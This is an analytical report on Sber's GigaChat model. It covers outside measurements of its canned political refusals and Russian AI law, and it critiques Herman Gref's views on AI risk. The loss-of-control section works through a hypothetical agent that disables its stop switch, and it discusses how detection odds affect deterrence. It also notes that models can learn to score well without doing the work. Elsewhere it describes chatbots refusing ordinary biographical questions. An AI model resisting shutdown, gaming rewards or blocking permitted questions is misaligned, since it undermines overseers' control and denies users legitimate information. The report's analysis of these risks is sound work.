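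That defence no longer fits the newer models. Antipov reports that GigaChat 4 scored 71.26% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on its own through the command line, against 30.30% for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. ITWeb describes how GigaChat 4 ported a Mario game to the Mac from the cartridge file alone. Attackers also look for flaws in commercial software by working out what a program does without its source code.

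The scores for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra also changed with the method of testing. Its model card in July listed 13.48% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. In November, Sber's comparison with GigaChat 4 listed 30.30% and 64.70% for the same model. The difference may come from better tools around the model or from a version that reasons for longer. Either way, the July figures understated what people could do with weights they had already downloaded.

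## 2025 and 2026: what outside tests of GigaChat found

Sber does not publish how often GigaChat declines to answer, but outsiders have measured it. In the largest of these studies, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) at Ghent University in Belgium asked 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures.

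### How the Ghent researchers counted

Every question was "Tell me about" followed by a name. The researchers took the names from a database of historical figures, keeping politicians, diplomats, military personnel, political scientists and social activists who had recent birth dates and a Wikipedia article in all six official languages of the United Nations. They questioned each model in whichever of those languages it supports. For GigaChat these were English and Russian, so it gave 4,742 of the 156,486 answers.

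The researchers distinguish hard censorship, in which a model declines to answer, from soft censorship, in which it answers but leaves out something most other models mention. They use "censorship" loosely, because outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone intended the result.

To find refusals, they gave each answer to another language model together with the person's Wikipedia summary. That model judged whether the two texts described the same person, or whether the answer was a refusal. An answer that only pointed to a search engine counted as a refusal. The researchers then sorted the refusals by their likely cause:

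- An error refusal is an error message in place of an answer, usually because a safety filter stopped the request.
- A canned refusal is a text that recurs word for word in answers about different people. Somebody probably wrote it in advance, and a filter inserts it.
- A generated refusal is any other refusal. The model composes it, presumably because of its training.

The cause matters for GigaChat because the filter stays on Sber's servers, while the effects of training travel with the open weights.

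For soft censorship, a model checked whether each description said that the person had committed or fought any of a list of international crimes, from genocide to corruption. It did the same for human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models with a usable answer mentioned something, the researchers counted an omission for each one that didn't. For example, if all 14 models describe a general and 12 mention accusations of war crimes, the other two have each made an omission.

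### GigaChat's refusals and omissions

The table gives the percentage of questions that some of the models refused in tests by Noels and colleagues. The birthplace columns combine results from all the languages in which the researchers questioned a model.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Russian | Born in Russia | Born in China | Born in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | 7.5 | 33.5 | 38.1 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
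| YandexGPT | 11.6 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 21.1 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini, default filters | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

In Russian, GigaChat refused for about 794 of 2,371 people (33.5%), the highest refusal rate for any model in any language. GigaChat and YandexGPT together gave about 9% of the answers in the study and, going by the published rates, about 56% of the refusals.

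Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were canned messages. These made up 33.2 points of its 33.5% refusal rate in Russian and all of its 7.5% rate in English. For YandexGPT in Russian, canned messages made up only 4.0 points of a 27.0% refusal rate, and the researchers classed the rest as generated.

A lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for GigaChat's refusals. It refused to discuss about 178 people in English and 794 in Russian, so it refused to discuss at least 616 or so people only in Russian. The GigaChat team prioritized Russian in training, so the model's knowledge should be at least as good in Russian as in English.

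The rate for people born in Russia, 38.1%, averages the two languages, so the rate in Russian alone was probably higher. GigaChat also refused 28.8% of questions about people born in Africa and 24.1% about people born in Latin America, compared with 16.0% for Americans. A filter that looked for subjects such as war or coups might produce this pattern, though the researchers did not test for it. GigaChat's lowest rate for any region was 15.8%, for Chinese figures, although the researchers write in their discussion that Russian models tend to refuse questions about Chinese figures at higher rates.

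DeepSeek and Qwen also refused most often about people from their own country, but their rates of 5.8% and 6.7% were far below GigaChat's. Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, refused none of the questions about people born in China, but it had one of the highest rates of omission. The most similar Western model was Gemini with its default filters. It refused most often about Americans, and, as with GigaChat, most of its refusals came from a check outside the model. GigaChat's refusal rate in Russian was still about ten times Gemini's.

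GigaChat did well on omissions. For 641 of the people, most models' English answers included an accusation of at least one crime on the list. GigaChat omitted such an accusation for 43 of them, or 6.7%, the third-lowest figure of the 14 models. Wenxiaoyan did so for 116. Among the 47 accused people born in Russia, GigaChat omitted an accusation for four and GPT-4o for eleven. The comparison slightly favors GigaChat, because the people it refused to discuss apparently stayed in the total but could not count as omissions. Its answers were also about twice as long as YandexGPT's, according to the appendix by Noels and colleagues, and longer answers have more room for accusations. On this evidence, GigaChat in English either declined to discuss a person or described them about as fully as Western models did.

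### How far the Ghent numbers go

The researchers tested a preview of GigaChat Max, version 1.0.26.20. *GigaChat Family* shows that GigaChat 2 was already in use by March 2025, a month before the Ghent preprint, and Sber has since released two more generations. But almost all the refusals were canned, so the study mainly describes a filter, which may not have changed with the model. Sber could have loosened it at any time since the tests or left it unchanged.

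The researchers say they can't separate refusals caused by a filter from those caused by missing knowledge or technical faults, and that using a model as the judge adds errors. For example, when Gemini explained that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, the judge marked its answer as a refusal. Such errors hardly affect the results for GigaChat, because hundreds of its messages are identical and easy to recognise.

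Birthplace is a cruder measure. People born in Russia include ministers and generals as well as imprisoned dissidents, so the 38.1% figure doesn't show whether the filter mostly blocks awkward answers about officials or mostly hides their critics. It also doesn't measure how GigaChat handles the war in Ukraine, since a politician born in Kyiv is outside the Russian group.

Agreement among models is only a proxy for truth. If all 14 learned from texts that omit a massacre, the test won't penalize any of them for omitting it. The panel was mostly Western, which may exaggerate omissions by models from elsewhere, but GigaChat still scored well.

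*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design. The study gave ten models, not including GigaChat, political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also reacted more to requests that could bring people together for collective action than to criticism, even if the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Running the same experiment on GigaChat, for example by requesting leaflets for a rally in Kazan and for one in an invented city, would show whether the filter reacts to politics in general or to politics in Russia.

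### Questions about the war

In January 2025 the independent Russian news outlet Meduza put blunter questions to GigaChat in a test it called "by no means scientific", and published the answers in *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025). GigaChat gave canned replies when the journalists asked what happened on 24 February 2022 (the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine), which side should concede, how the opposition politician Alexei Navalny died, and what political regime Russia has. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered similar questions in Russian. It reported that Ukraine and most countries say Russia started the war, and it described the Russian regime as "authoritarian or hybrid".

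GigaChat was less consistent about China. It explained the dispute over Taiwan's status at length. It refused two questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but answered another in detail and described the army's killing of civilians, so the filter evidently blocked information that the model had.

These refusals don't show whether GigaChat is accurate about the war. A small test of a newer model gives some idea of how GigaChat might answer without Sber's filter. *Iva's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running the published weights of a GigaChat 3 preview, which don't include the filter. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 21 questions on subjects sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war, and graded the answers. GigaChat refused two of the questions in English and three in Russian. Claude judged three of the Russian answers biased towards Russia, the same number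 as for GPT-4o. When Iva put 21 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to Qwen, Claude judged 19 of the answers biased towards the Chinese Communist Party, in both English and Chinese.

This is weak evidence, because the test had only 21 questions and a model both wrote them and judged the answers. But it fits the Ghent finding that GigaChat's refusals came from the filter. If both findings are right, someone who downloads the weights gets a model that answers most questions about the war, while a customer in Moscow using Sber's own service gets the canned message.

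Ukrainian and Russian critics fault Russian models for opposite reasons. *Sovereign Intelligence*, published by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, reports that GigaChat and YandexGPT consistently evade questions about Crimea and about war crimes such as those in Bucha. The group does not state how many questions the testers asked. It also reports that former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of Russia's Human Rights Council have accused Russian models of liberal bias and a lack of patriotism. Nationalists want the models to state outright that the occupied regions belong to Russia.

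In *Generative Neural Networks as a Tool for Shaping Political Consciousness*, Yamanova (2026) makes the same complaint as the nationalists, concluding that Russian models depend on the same training data as Western ones and offer no alternative set of values. She works at the government's Financial University, and her state-funded research put 43 questions about politics to six chatbots, including GigaChat. A Skolkovo study, however, found statistically significant cultural differences between the two Russian models and those from the United States and China. The Skolkovo team also warns that results from standard questionnaires change with the language of the questions.

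The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports a related problem in leading models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Deference to repressive governments is therefore not unique to Russian models, although refusing a third of simple biographical questions was unusual among the models the Ghent team tested.

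### What Russian law demands of a chatbot

The Ghent and Meduza tests took place more than a year before Russia had a law on AI, so that law can't explain the refusals. Russia's general speech laws did apply. In March 2022 it became a crime to spread knowingly false information about the armed forces, and "discrediting" them is also punishable. Courts have treated accounts of the killings in Bucha as false information, so a chatbot that described them accurately could expose the company that runs it to prosecution or a fine.

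*Punished for a Prompt*, published by T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science, gives this risk as the main reason Russian developers rely on filters. The state keeps adding people to its list of "foreign agents" and organisations to its list of "undesirable" ones, and developers can update a filter as the lists change.

A draft AI law that the outlet analysed in the spring of 2026 would have strengthened the incentive to block questions. It made developers and operators liable for illegal output if they knew or should have known that it was possible, but exempted those who had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. Blocking more questions would therefore have given a company a better defence in court, and the draft contained no matching penalty for blocking too many.

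The law that Putin signed in July 2026 is narrower and mainly offers developers incentives, according to a summary by the law firm Denuo, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its content rules apply mainly to models whose developers choose to seek "sovereign" or "national" status. A Russian company must develop a sovereign model itself and control it from start to finish, while a national model may include foreign open-source parts. Both must comply with Russian law and with Russia's traditional moral and spiritual values, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). In return, the government may require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only such models. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center, the government will also set a procedure for confirming that a sovereign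 model conforms to these values.

These duties and a requirement to label AI-generated sound and pictures take effect on 1 March 2027. Xinhua reports that existing systems that process and store their data in Russia are exempt until September 2032. This exemption may cover some of Sber's systems. As of December 2026, the AI law does not oblige Sber to align GigaChat with traditional values.

GigaChat's refusals may reflect both legal compliance and Sber's own choices, but the law plausibly explains the refusals about the war. YandexGPT, made by a different company under the same laws, also refused about a quarter of the Russian questions, which suggests that the two companies were responding to the same pressure. One defence of Sber's approach is that a chatbot that had to discuss the invasion within the law might repeat the official account, while a refusal at least doesn't mislead anyone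 about what happened.

Other refusals are harder to explain by the law. GigaChat declined to say what Xi Jinping and Winnie the Pooh have in common, a joke about the Chinese leader that has nothing to do with the Russian army. It refused more than a quarter of the questions about people born in Africa. Russian law applies equally to answers in English and Russian, yet GigaChat refused more than four times as often in Russian. Sber may have written its list of blocked subjects mainly in Russian, or it may have worried mostly about Russian readers, including officials. Either would be a company decision about managing legal risk. Liu and colleagues expect intermediaries in this position to restrict too much, because they are penalized for forbidden answers they let through but not for harmless ones they block.

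A high refusal rate does not mean tight control. T-invariant reports that users can get round such restrictions, and Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models they tested were not the hardest to circumvent.

### Sber's explanation

Sber gives users its explanation in GigaChat's canned messages. The version Meduza received most often states that GigaChat has no opinions of its own and does not reflect its developers' views, that it draws on open data which may contain inaccuracies, and that "discussions on certain topics are temporarily restricted" to prevent misunderstandings. Another version gives contradictory sources as the reason, and none of the messages mentions the law.

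Concern about accuracy doesn't explain why Sber restricts these subjects and not others. Language models do invent facts, and a wrong casualty figure from a state bank's chatbot would be embarrassing, but GigaChat could equally be wrong about medicine or tax. The events of 24 February 2022 are among the best documented of the decade, and GigaChat summarised the complicated question of Taiwan. Calling the restrictions temporary would mean more if Sber gave a date or condition for lifting them.

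Two of the messages did more than decline to answer. After the second question about Navalny, GigaChat told the journalists to try again in an hour. After the question about Xi, it asked them to log in with Sber ID, the bank's customer account, or contact support, which would review the request within 24 hours. This may be an ordinary defence against abuse, but T-invariant points out that the police and security services have access to the servers of companies such as Sber, and that people already avoid subjects they consider risky. A user who has just asked about Navalny may not want to continue under their own name.

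A more honest message could easily say that Russian law limits what the service may tell users about the subject and suggest where else to look. Users would then know that an answer exists, though a company in Russia might consider even that message risky.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

None of these testers asked GigaChat for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Their results are strong evidence that Sber controls its service's answers about politics, but they don't show whether GigaChat would help with dangerous requests. Filtering political topics has little in common with recognising danger. A filter can recognise Navalny's name in any sentence, but a dangerous request may contain no telltale word. For example, a network's administrator and an intruder could use identical words to ask for a program that finds its unpatched servers.

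Sber's effort on political topics doesn't imply that it neglected weapons, since it may have separate checks for both. The Ghent tests show that Sber had a working way to replace an answer with a prepared message, which it could also use against requests for malware or poisons.

The Ghent method would suit the missing test. Researchers could send several hundred dangerous requests in Russian and English to Sber's service, count the canned messages and have specialists judge the remaining answers. They could then send the same requests to the same model running from its open weights. The difference between the two results would show how much of GigaChat's protection against misuse exists only on Sber's servers.

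## Herman Gref on AGI and the risks of AI, up to December 2026

Herman Gref spoke repeatedly in 2026 about the dangers he sees in AI, at business forums, in parliament and at Sber's own conferences. He heads Sber's Executive Board, which promised in March 2021 not to let AI get out of control, so his view of how that could happen affects how the bank keeps its promise.

In October 2026 Gref dated his own alarm about AI to about two years earlier, when he understood where AI was heading but not which functions it would master or what would be left for people. He thought Russia had gone through this crisis a little earlier than other countries. He said people's old worries had since receded but new ones had appeared, according to the news agency Prime.

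In 2024 Gref worried about what people would still be needed for, rather than about catastrophic risk. In 2026 he also talked about military rivalry, unreliable agents and the idea that AI might escape control. He called the military danger huge but described escape as a nightmare that people invent.

### A military lead

On 5 June 2026, Gref spoke at Sber's traditional breakfast at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, Russia's main annual business gathering. He said there was a huge risk of somebody trying to use AI to gain a "critical lead" in military technology, and that this must not happen. He compared the period to the Manhattan Project. The wording comes from *Herman Gref on AI military applications*, a page on CEOInterviews, a site that quotes executives from videos of their talks.

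Gref did not name a country in that passage, but he was probably thinking of an American lead. At the same breakfast he called the United States the absolute leader in AI, and he runs a state-controlled bank in a country at war.

Rivals can prevent a critical lead by catching up or by agreeing on limits and letting each other check them. After 1945 the Soviet Union caught up, testing its own bomb in 1949, while the first treaties limiting nuclear weapons came only in the 1960s. Gref's other remarks that week were about catching up. Racing to catch up discourages safety testing. Suppose a developer is seven months behind its rival and needs two months to test a new model properly for dangerous abilities. Testing would extend the gap to nine months, and a manager who thinks the race is decisive will be tempted to skip the tests. The rival's managers may be tempted to do the same to protect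 their shrinking lead.

Gref put Russia six to eight months behind China and called the gap "not critical", according to CEOInterviews' *Herman Gref on AI development gap*. He blamed it on a lack of computing power. He also put China about half a year behind the United States in AI development but ahead in adoption. Together, the two gaps put Russia 12 to 14 months behind the United States. He did not say how long a lead has to be to become critical, but if a year is enough, the United States already had the kind of lead he wanted to prevent.

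At AI Journey on 26 November, Gref said that progress in AI had sped up two to three times in 2026, as reported in РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). At that pace, six months of progress equals what used to take 12 to 18, so a gap of the same number of months represents more progress than before.

Gref became more pessimistic about Russia's gap with the leading AI countries between June and September. In June he said that Russia was among the top five countries in AI and was catching up with the leaders, according to BFM.ru. On 23 September, at Sber's annual technology conference GigaConf, he put the gap to Chinese models at about six months "by all estimates" and feared that it would persist. He said the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the Presidential Administration,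 replied that there are limits to making models bigger and that how people use them matters much more, the radio station Говорит Москва reported.

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) is harsher. It argues that almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models and that officials exaggerate the country's importance. The claim about foreign models doesn't fit GigaChat, which Sber says it trained from scratch. But Gref's top-five ranking is weak evidence of quality, because few countries have large models of their own and a country could be fifth while still far behind the first two.

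### The case against dwelling on risk

The day after the breakfast, Gref told the forum that AI was the first technology to have "set out to hack the human brain" and was doing so at a frightening speed. He said people could not keep up or adapt themselves and their institutions. RT's *Director del mayor banco ruso* (2026) doesn't explain what he meant by hacking. He may have meant manipulation, or that AI, unlike earlier machines, imitates thinking.

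Gref went on to warn against exaggerating the risks of AI. He acknowledged that they were an important part of the subject, but said that some people try to master the process while others make themselves victims, concentrate on risks and may lose the race. He gave Europe as an example of the second group, saying it had dropped out of the race because it began managing risks in advance.

Gref's own account of Russia's position weakens this example. In June 2026 Russia had no law on large AI models and only a voluntary ethics code, yet it trailed China and the United States. Gref blamed a lack of computing power. Europe may be behind for the same reason, or because its companies had less money to spend. The timing also weakens his argument, because American companies had been ahead for years when the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August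 2025. Earlier European rules, such as those on personal data, may have done some damage, but Gref would need to separate their effect from the effects of money and chips.

His division of people into masters and victims also leaves out those who manage risks in advance, as banks do. Before lending, a bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default, and it sets money aside for losses that haven't happened yet. Sber would not call its credit staff victims for doing this. A bank can be too cautious and lose income by refusing too many borrowers, but the remedy is to estimate the risk better.

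### In front of the senators

Gref presented a report on AI to the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, on 17 July. Коммерсантъ's *Я ему про Anthropic, а он мне про Palantir* ("I tell him about Anthropic, and he tells me about Palantir", 2026) calls the report programmatic and Gref one of Russia's notable AI enthusiasts. He described in detail how neural networks could enter every area of life, and noted the rivalry between countries and the risks of autonomous military AI. The senators acknowledged that the speech was educational but concentrated on the technology's flaws, including a possible tendency to commit war crimes. The headline plays on a Russian saying about people who talk past each other. Palantir is an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services.

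The senators' worry differs from the danger Gref had described in June. He feared that one side would get too far ahead, and a balance between the two sides would remove that danger. But both armies would then have autonomous drones that could still fire on soldiers trying to surrender.

On the same day, Gref said he feared that no country was ready for the cyberthreats that come with AI. He said measures to improve coordination and protect sensitive information were being discussed at the presidential level, and that the next threat would come from quantum technology, according to RT, which cited TASS. Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption. Gref shares his concern about cyberthreats with Kuznetsov and Lebed, who describe AI mainly as a weapon for hackers.

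### AGI, the "monster" and joining people with AI

Gref's most detailed remarks on AGI come from GigaConf in September. He expected that people would declare the next AI models to be AGI. The problem then, he said, would be less what to call the achievement than how to combine people and AI effectively. He said it would be a colossal breakthrough for a person to use all of AI's abilities naturally in complex thinking. He expected this breakthrough between the 2030s and the 2040s, and definitely not around the end of the 2020s, according to В городе N, a Nizhny Novgorod news site that relayed TASS's report.

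At the same conference he said that no "monster" would replace the human mind altogether, and that he expected AI to be a very rational complement to human abilities, Prime reported. He thought AI could already make up for several of the human brain's shortcomings, but called it "a big question" whether anybody could build a system equal to the brain in efficiency and ability.

These remarks are consistent if AGI is mainly a label that a company can give a model for passing certain tests, even if the model can't do everything a brain can. Russia's AI law, which the Federation Council approved on the day of Gref's speech, already defines ordinary large models in similar terms, by performance comparable to a person's, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). By that definition, several chatbots are close to AGI, and the declaration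 Gref expects would change little.

Gref's doubt about matching the brain offers limited reassurance, because an inefficient model can still be capable. A brain runs on about 20 watts. The sixteen Nvidia H100 processors in the example set-up for GigaChat 4 can draw up to 700 watts each, or 11,200 watts together, which is 560 times as much. Machines may remain less efficient than the brain for a long time. But a model doesn't have to be efficient to break into a power company's network, and an attacker may be willing to pay for the electricity.

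By Gref's dates, developers could declare their next models to be AGI in 2027, but he expects the deep joining of people and AI a decade or more later. In the years between, he predicts, AI systems will have very high abilities, but people won't yet be able to use them naturally. By his estimate of Russia's lag, a Russian model of that class would follow the American one in about a year. Sber published the weights of its last two flagship models, so if it kept doing this, anybody could download the Russian one.

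His September hope also conflicts with his June warning. If AI sets out to hack the human brain, people who do all their complex thinking through AI are easier to hack. An assistant that supplies every option a manager considers can steer the decision by leaving one out, and the manager would have no independent judgment to check it against. Gref may have a good answer, such as assistants that each person controls, but his reported remarks don't connect the two subjects.

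### What agents can and cannot do

Gref is most specific about the unreliability of AI agents, which he has to make decisions about at work. He told GigaConf that agent systems had been at most 55% accurate a year earlier. He now considered them reliable at carrying out tasks, but said it was "a big question" whether anybody could trust them with complex ones. He thought each company should weigh the risks and decide for itself. According to Prime, he said large models had definitely overtaken the best experts in finance, but needed more work before companies could use them as reliably as ordinary systems built over decades.

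A model can outperform an expert and still be untrustworthy, because small errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks correctly, but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. To complete 90% of hundred-step tasks, it would need to get 99.9% of the steps right. An agent that completes 55% of them already gets about 99.4% of its steps right, so it would look excellent in a test of single steps. Two months after Gref's warning, Sber released GigaChat 4 for tasks of more than a hundred steps and promised that it corrects its own mistakes. How far customers can trust it depends on how well it does that.

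Sber already lets AI make nearly all its decisions about individual customers, which isn't necessarily inconsistent with Gref's caution about complex tasks. Consumer lending involves short, repetitive decisions, and the bank learns within months whether the model made good ones. Rebuilding a payment system is a long job that the bank does once. Gref's caution is the sort of judgment people learn from experience with the technology, and it is the strongest part of what he says about risk.

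The advice that each company should decide for itself works when the company bears the losses from its own mistakes. If a retailer's agent orders 40,000 umbrellas instead of 4,000, the retailer loses money and will be more careful. If the agent gets into a supplier's computers while looking for a better price, the supplier suffers, so the retailer has less reason to guard against that harm in advance. The problem is far greater with a model that could help somebody spread a disease, because no company can cover the losses from an epidemic.

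In June, at a management forum at SberUniversity, the bank's corporate university, Gref said AI was becoming a full participant in work and management, while people's role was shifting towards setting goals, making decisions and taking responsibility for the result, Lenta.ru reported. The first and last of these roles are plausible at a bank like Sber, where managers choose the goals and, at least in principle, answer for the results, but AI already makes most of the decisions.

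### Work and purpose

Gref treats job losses from AI as a real but manageable problem. He told the Moscow Startup Summit on 29 September that he was not very worried about his own job, because he didn't expect AI to be able to replace the head of a company in the next ten years. But he thought heads of large companies should consider what will happen to their staff. He said he spends a lot of time inventing new businesses for people whose banking jobs are automated, according to РИА Новости.

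At Sber's Investor Day on 12 November, Gref predicted that the role of people would "paradoxically" grow substantially. AI would gradually take over writing code and developing new products. People would still innovate, create new business models, study customers' needs and propose fundamentally new services, because nobody could yet trust AI to rethink the basis of a business, Prime reported. The line between developing new products and proposing fundamentally new services is thin. The work Gref expects people to keep is also skilled, and a cashier whose branch closes may not be able to join the small team that designs the next business model.

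Gref's forecasts about AGI and chief executives are hard to reconcile. Running a company consists largely of intellectual tasks, so AGI should be able to do it. If the next models are AGI in the full sense, chief executives' jobs seem unlikely to be safe for another ten years. Gref could resolve this by treating AGI as just a label, or by arguing that a chief executive also needs trust, contacts and legal responsibility. The second argument is reasonable, but it applies to very few jobs.

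On 4 December Gref named AI as the main tool for raising productivity while the Russian economy cools, according to РБК. When output hardly grows, higher output per worker means that companies need fewer workers, unless workers were scarce to begin with. On the sidelines of AI Journey in November, he said that there was an AI bubble but that it did not threaten the world economy, RT reported.

Gref recommends that people who lose their sense of purpose turn to other people. He said in October that if he lost his motivation, asking AI for advice would be the last thing he'd think of, because an experienced person notices things that nobody puts into words. He was speaking at a SberUniversity conference called "More than Learning", whose theme was the search for inner bearings in a changing world, according to Аргументы и факты. The advice is sensible, though it comes from the head of a company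 that offers millions of people a chatbot with a long-term memory for facts about them.

### Loss of control

Gref made his clearest statement on loss of control at the same conference, on 23 October. He said that AI was not yet able to get out of control and that people invent such nightmares themselves. "It gets out of control when fraudsters use it against us", he said, and concluded that we should fear people who use AI faster than we do, according to РИА Новости.

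Gref's conclusion replaces one danger with another. When a fraudster uses AI to imitate a grandson's voice, the AI is under control, though the wrong person has it. Protecting pensioners from fraud does nothing about the separate danger of a system that resists its own operators. A banker would understandably think of fraudsters first, because banks deal with them every day, while few people have encountered an AI that resisted its operators. But banks also prepare for financial crises they have never been through, because the frequency of past losses is a poor guide to rare and very large ones.

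He gave some reasons for his confidence at the same event. He said AI was still a "baby", however frightening or advanced it looked. Almost all of it, he said, was built on large language models, which learn from human language and are therefore a product of human knowledge. He said these models are faster than people and miss no pattern, but have only an intellectual function and no emotional ones, РИА Новости reported.

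Comparing AI to a child is an argument against complacency, because children grow up. Parents who want their child to become an honest adult teach honesty before the child is stronger than they are. Gref says that progress sped up two to three times in 2026, so he should expect AI to mature quickly.

Models also no longer learn only from what people have written. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, for example, also learned from scores on its own answers. A model trained this way can find methods that no person has described, including ways to get a high score without doing the work. Even a model that learned only from human writing would have learned from accounts of fraud, sabotage and escape as well as from textbooks.

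Gref's point about emotions doesn't answer the fear either, because the usual argument for loss of control doesn't assume that an AI has emotions. For example, an agent might move a bank's customer records to a new system every night, and its training might have led it to choose whatever makes finishing most likely. If an operator halts the job on one night in ten, disabling the stop switch would let the agent finish every night instead of nine nights in ten. The agent would therefore prefer to disable the switch, even without anger or fear of death.

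Developers can train the agent to treat tampering with the switch as a failure, but the penalty has to be large enough. Disabling the switch gains the agent an average of a tenth of a finished job per night. If it expects the operator to notice half the time, the penalty must exceed a fifth of a finished job, because half of a fifth is a tenth. If it expects discovery one time in a hundred, the penalty must exceed ten finished jobs. An agent that gets better at judging when nobody is watching therefore becomes harder to deter. This is why many researchers think that greater ability makes the problem worse, and why the poor reliability of today's agents is only temporarily reassuring.

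One serious objection to this argument is that it assumes a single-minded agent, while real models learn a mixture of habits, many of them from people who obey instructions. An agent that has seen millions of examples of employees asking permission may ask permission too. Experiments could support this objection, but Gref did not make it. He said that AI can't escape yet, and a single agent breaking out of its test environment without a fraudster's help would disprove this.

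### A complement that acts for itself

When Gref says that AI will complement people, he is predicting how they will use it. That prediction addresses the fear that people will have nothing left to do, because a complement makes a person's contribution more valuable, as the calculator did for accountants. It doesn't address the fear that AI will escape human control. Millions of people could use a model as a complement while one copy of it, running overnight on a company's server, did something its owners would have forbidden.

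The claim that AI complements people could bear on control if people checked what the AI did. But Gref says that people can't keep pace with AI, and he praises it for noticing patterns that they miss. That makes it difficult for them to supervise. Keeping people in charge would depend less on the idea of a complement than on tools for checking AI, such as logs, limits on what an agent may access, and a second system that monitors the first.

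In October Gref came closer to this problem than in any of his other remarks. He said he had been alarmed two years earlier because the instrument people had invented "is beginning to be a subject in itself". The Russian word he used, *subyektny*, describes someone who acts on their own account rather than being acted upon. He used the present tense, so he seems to think this is still happening.

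Gref's description of AI as a subject is compatible with his ruling out a monster in September. The monster he meant would replace the human mind altogether, and an employee is a subject who replaces nobody's mind. His remarks describe AI as something like a gifted junior employee, who has initiative and makes mistakes. That description is consistent for a system that is still weaker than the people around it. But companies control employees through contracts, wages, reputation and the law, none of which works on a program in the same way. If an instrument has begun to act on its own, that raises the question of who can stop it, and Gref's answer was that people invent such nightmares.

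The strongest version of his view would be as follows. States and criminals already use AI to do harm, and a country without its own models and specialists can neither understand the threat nor defend itself. Today's agents fail too often to carry out a long plan against their operators, so companies should gradually give them harder tasks as they prove reliable, and keep people responsible for the goals. Arguing about the word AGI does not help with any of this. Fear is useless unless it leads to action, as he knows from having felt it. If AI becomes dangerous in itself, the people who have worked with it most closely will be the first to notice.

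Gref is right that misuse is the more immediate danger and that gradual trust is a good rule for agents. The weak point in his position is the word "yet". He accepts that AI is gaining speed and independence, so his confidence has to end at some point, but he has not said what would change his mind. He could name a warning sign, such as an agent hiding an action from its operator during a test, and say what Sber would do if it appeared.

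The physical consequences of being late are growing, because a faulty robot can injure people, while a faulty chatbot gives bad advice. Gref said in June that Sber was developing a new generation of humanoid robots, and in November that AI had moved from the virtual world into the real one in 2026.

### Other managers at Sber

Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, also compares AI to nuclear weapons, but he stresses the benefits of having it. At AI Journey in late 2025 he told Reuters that AI was "like a nuclear project" and that a new "nuclear club" was forming of countries with their own large language models. According to Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, who reported the interview, he expected leadership in AI to bring as much influence as nuclear weapons, and he counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown technology. According to *AI Is Like a Nuclear Project*, a summary of the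 interview, he put the United States and China about six to nine months ahead and considered reliance on foreign models in public services, health care and education an unacceptable security risk.

Gref makes the nuclear comparison from the viewpoint of a country that fears another country's bomb, while Vedyakhin makes it from that of a country that already has one. Neither concludes that AI needs the kind of controls governments eventually placed on nuclear weapons, which restricted the spread of materials and designs and relied on inspections. Sber does roughly the opposite by publishing the weights of GigaChat 4. If AI resembles a nuclear project, publishing them is proliferation. If publishing them is harmless, as it may be while stronger Chinese models are also free, then GigaChat is not yet much like a bomb, and the comparison serves mainly as an argument for the state to pay for more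 computing power.

Vedyakhin has changed his emphasis since 2020, when he put loss of control first in his list of AI's risks. In July 2026 the AI Alliance published remarks he made at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference under the heading "controlled autonomy". The Russian stand there presented GigaNetwork, a platform where AI agents from different companies negotiate directly with one another. According to the Alliance, the stand confirmed that businesses were moving from experimenting with agents to fully delegating financially significant tasks to them. Two months later Gref told GigaConf that trusting agents with complex tasks was still a big question.

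Negotiation is a good test of which of them is right. A supermarket's agent and a dairy's agent could agree on the price of milk in seconds, and a person could approve the contract before it bound either company. That would count as controlled autonomy. If the companies skip the approval because the agents settle thousands of contracts a day, control depends on limits set in advance, such as a maximum price and quantity. Two agents that stay within their limits can still produce a result neither company wanted, for example by each raising its price in response to the other.

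## Sber's commitments beside those of Western frontier developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, which does for whole models what a supermarket's price limit does for its agent on a smaller scale. Sber has not published one. The size of this gap depends on what the frameworks require of the companies, and Anthropic's has been less binding on the company since February 2026.

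### How a frontier safety framework works

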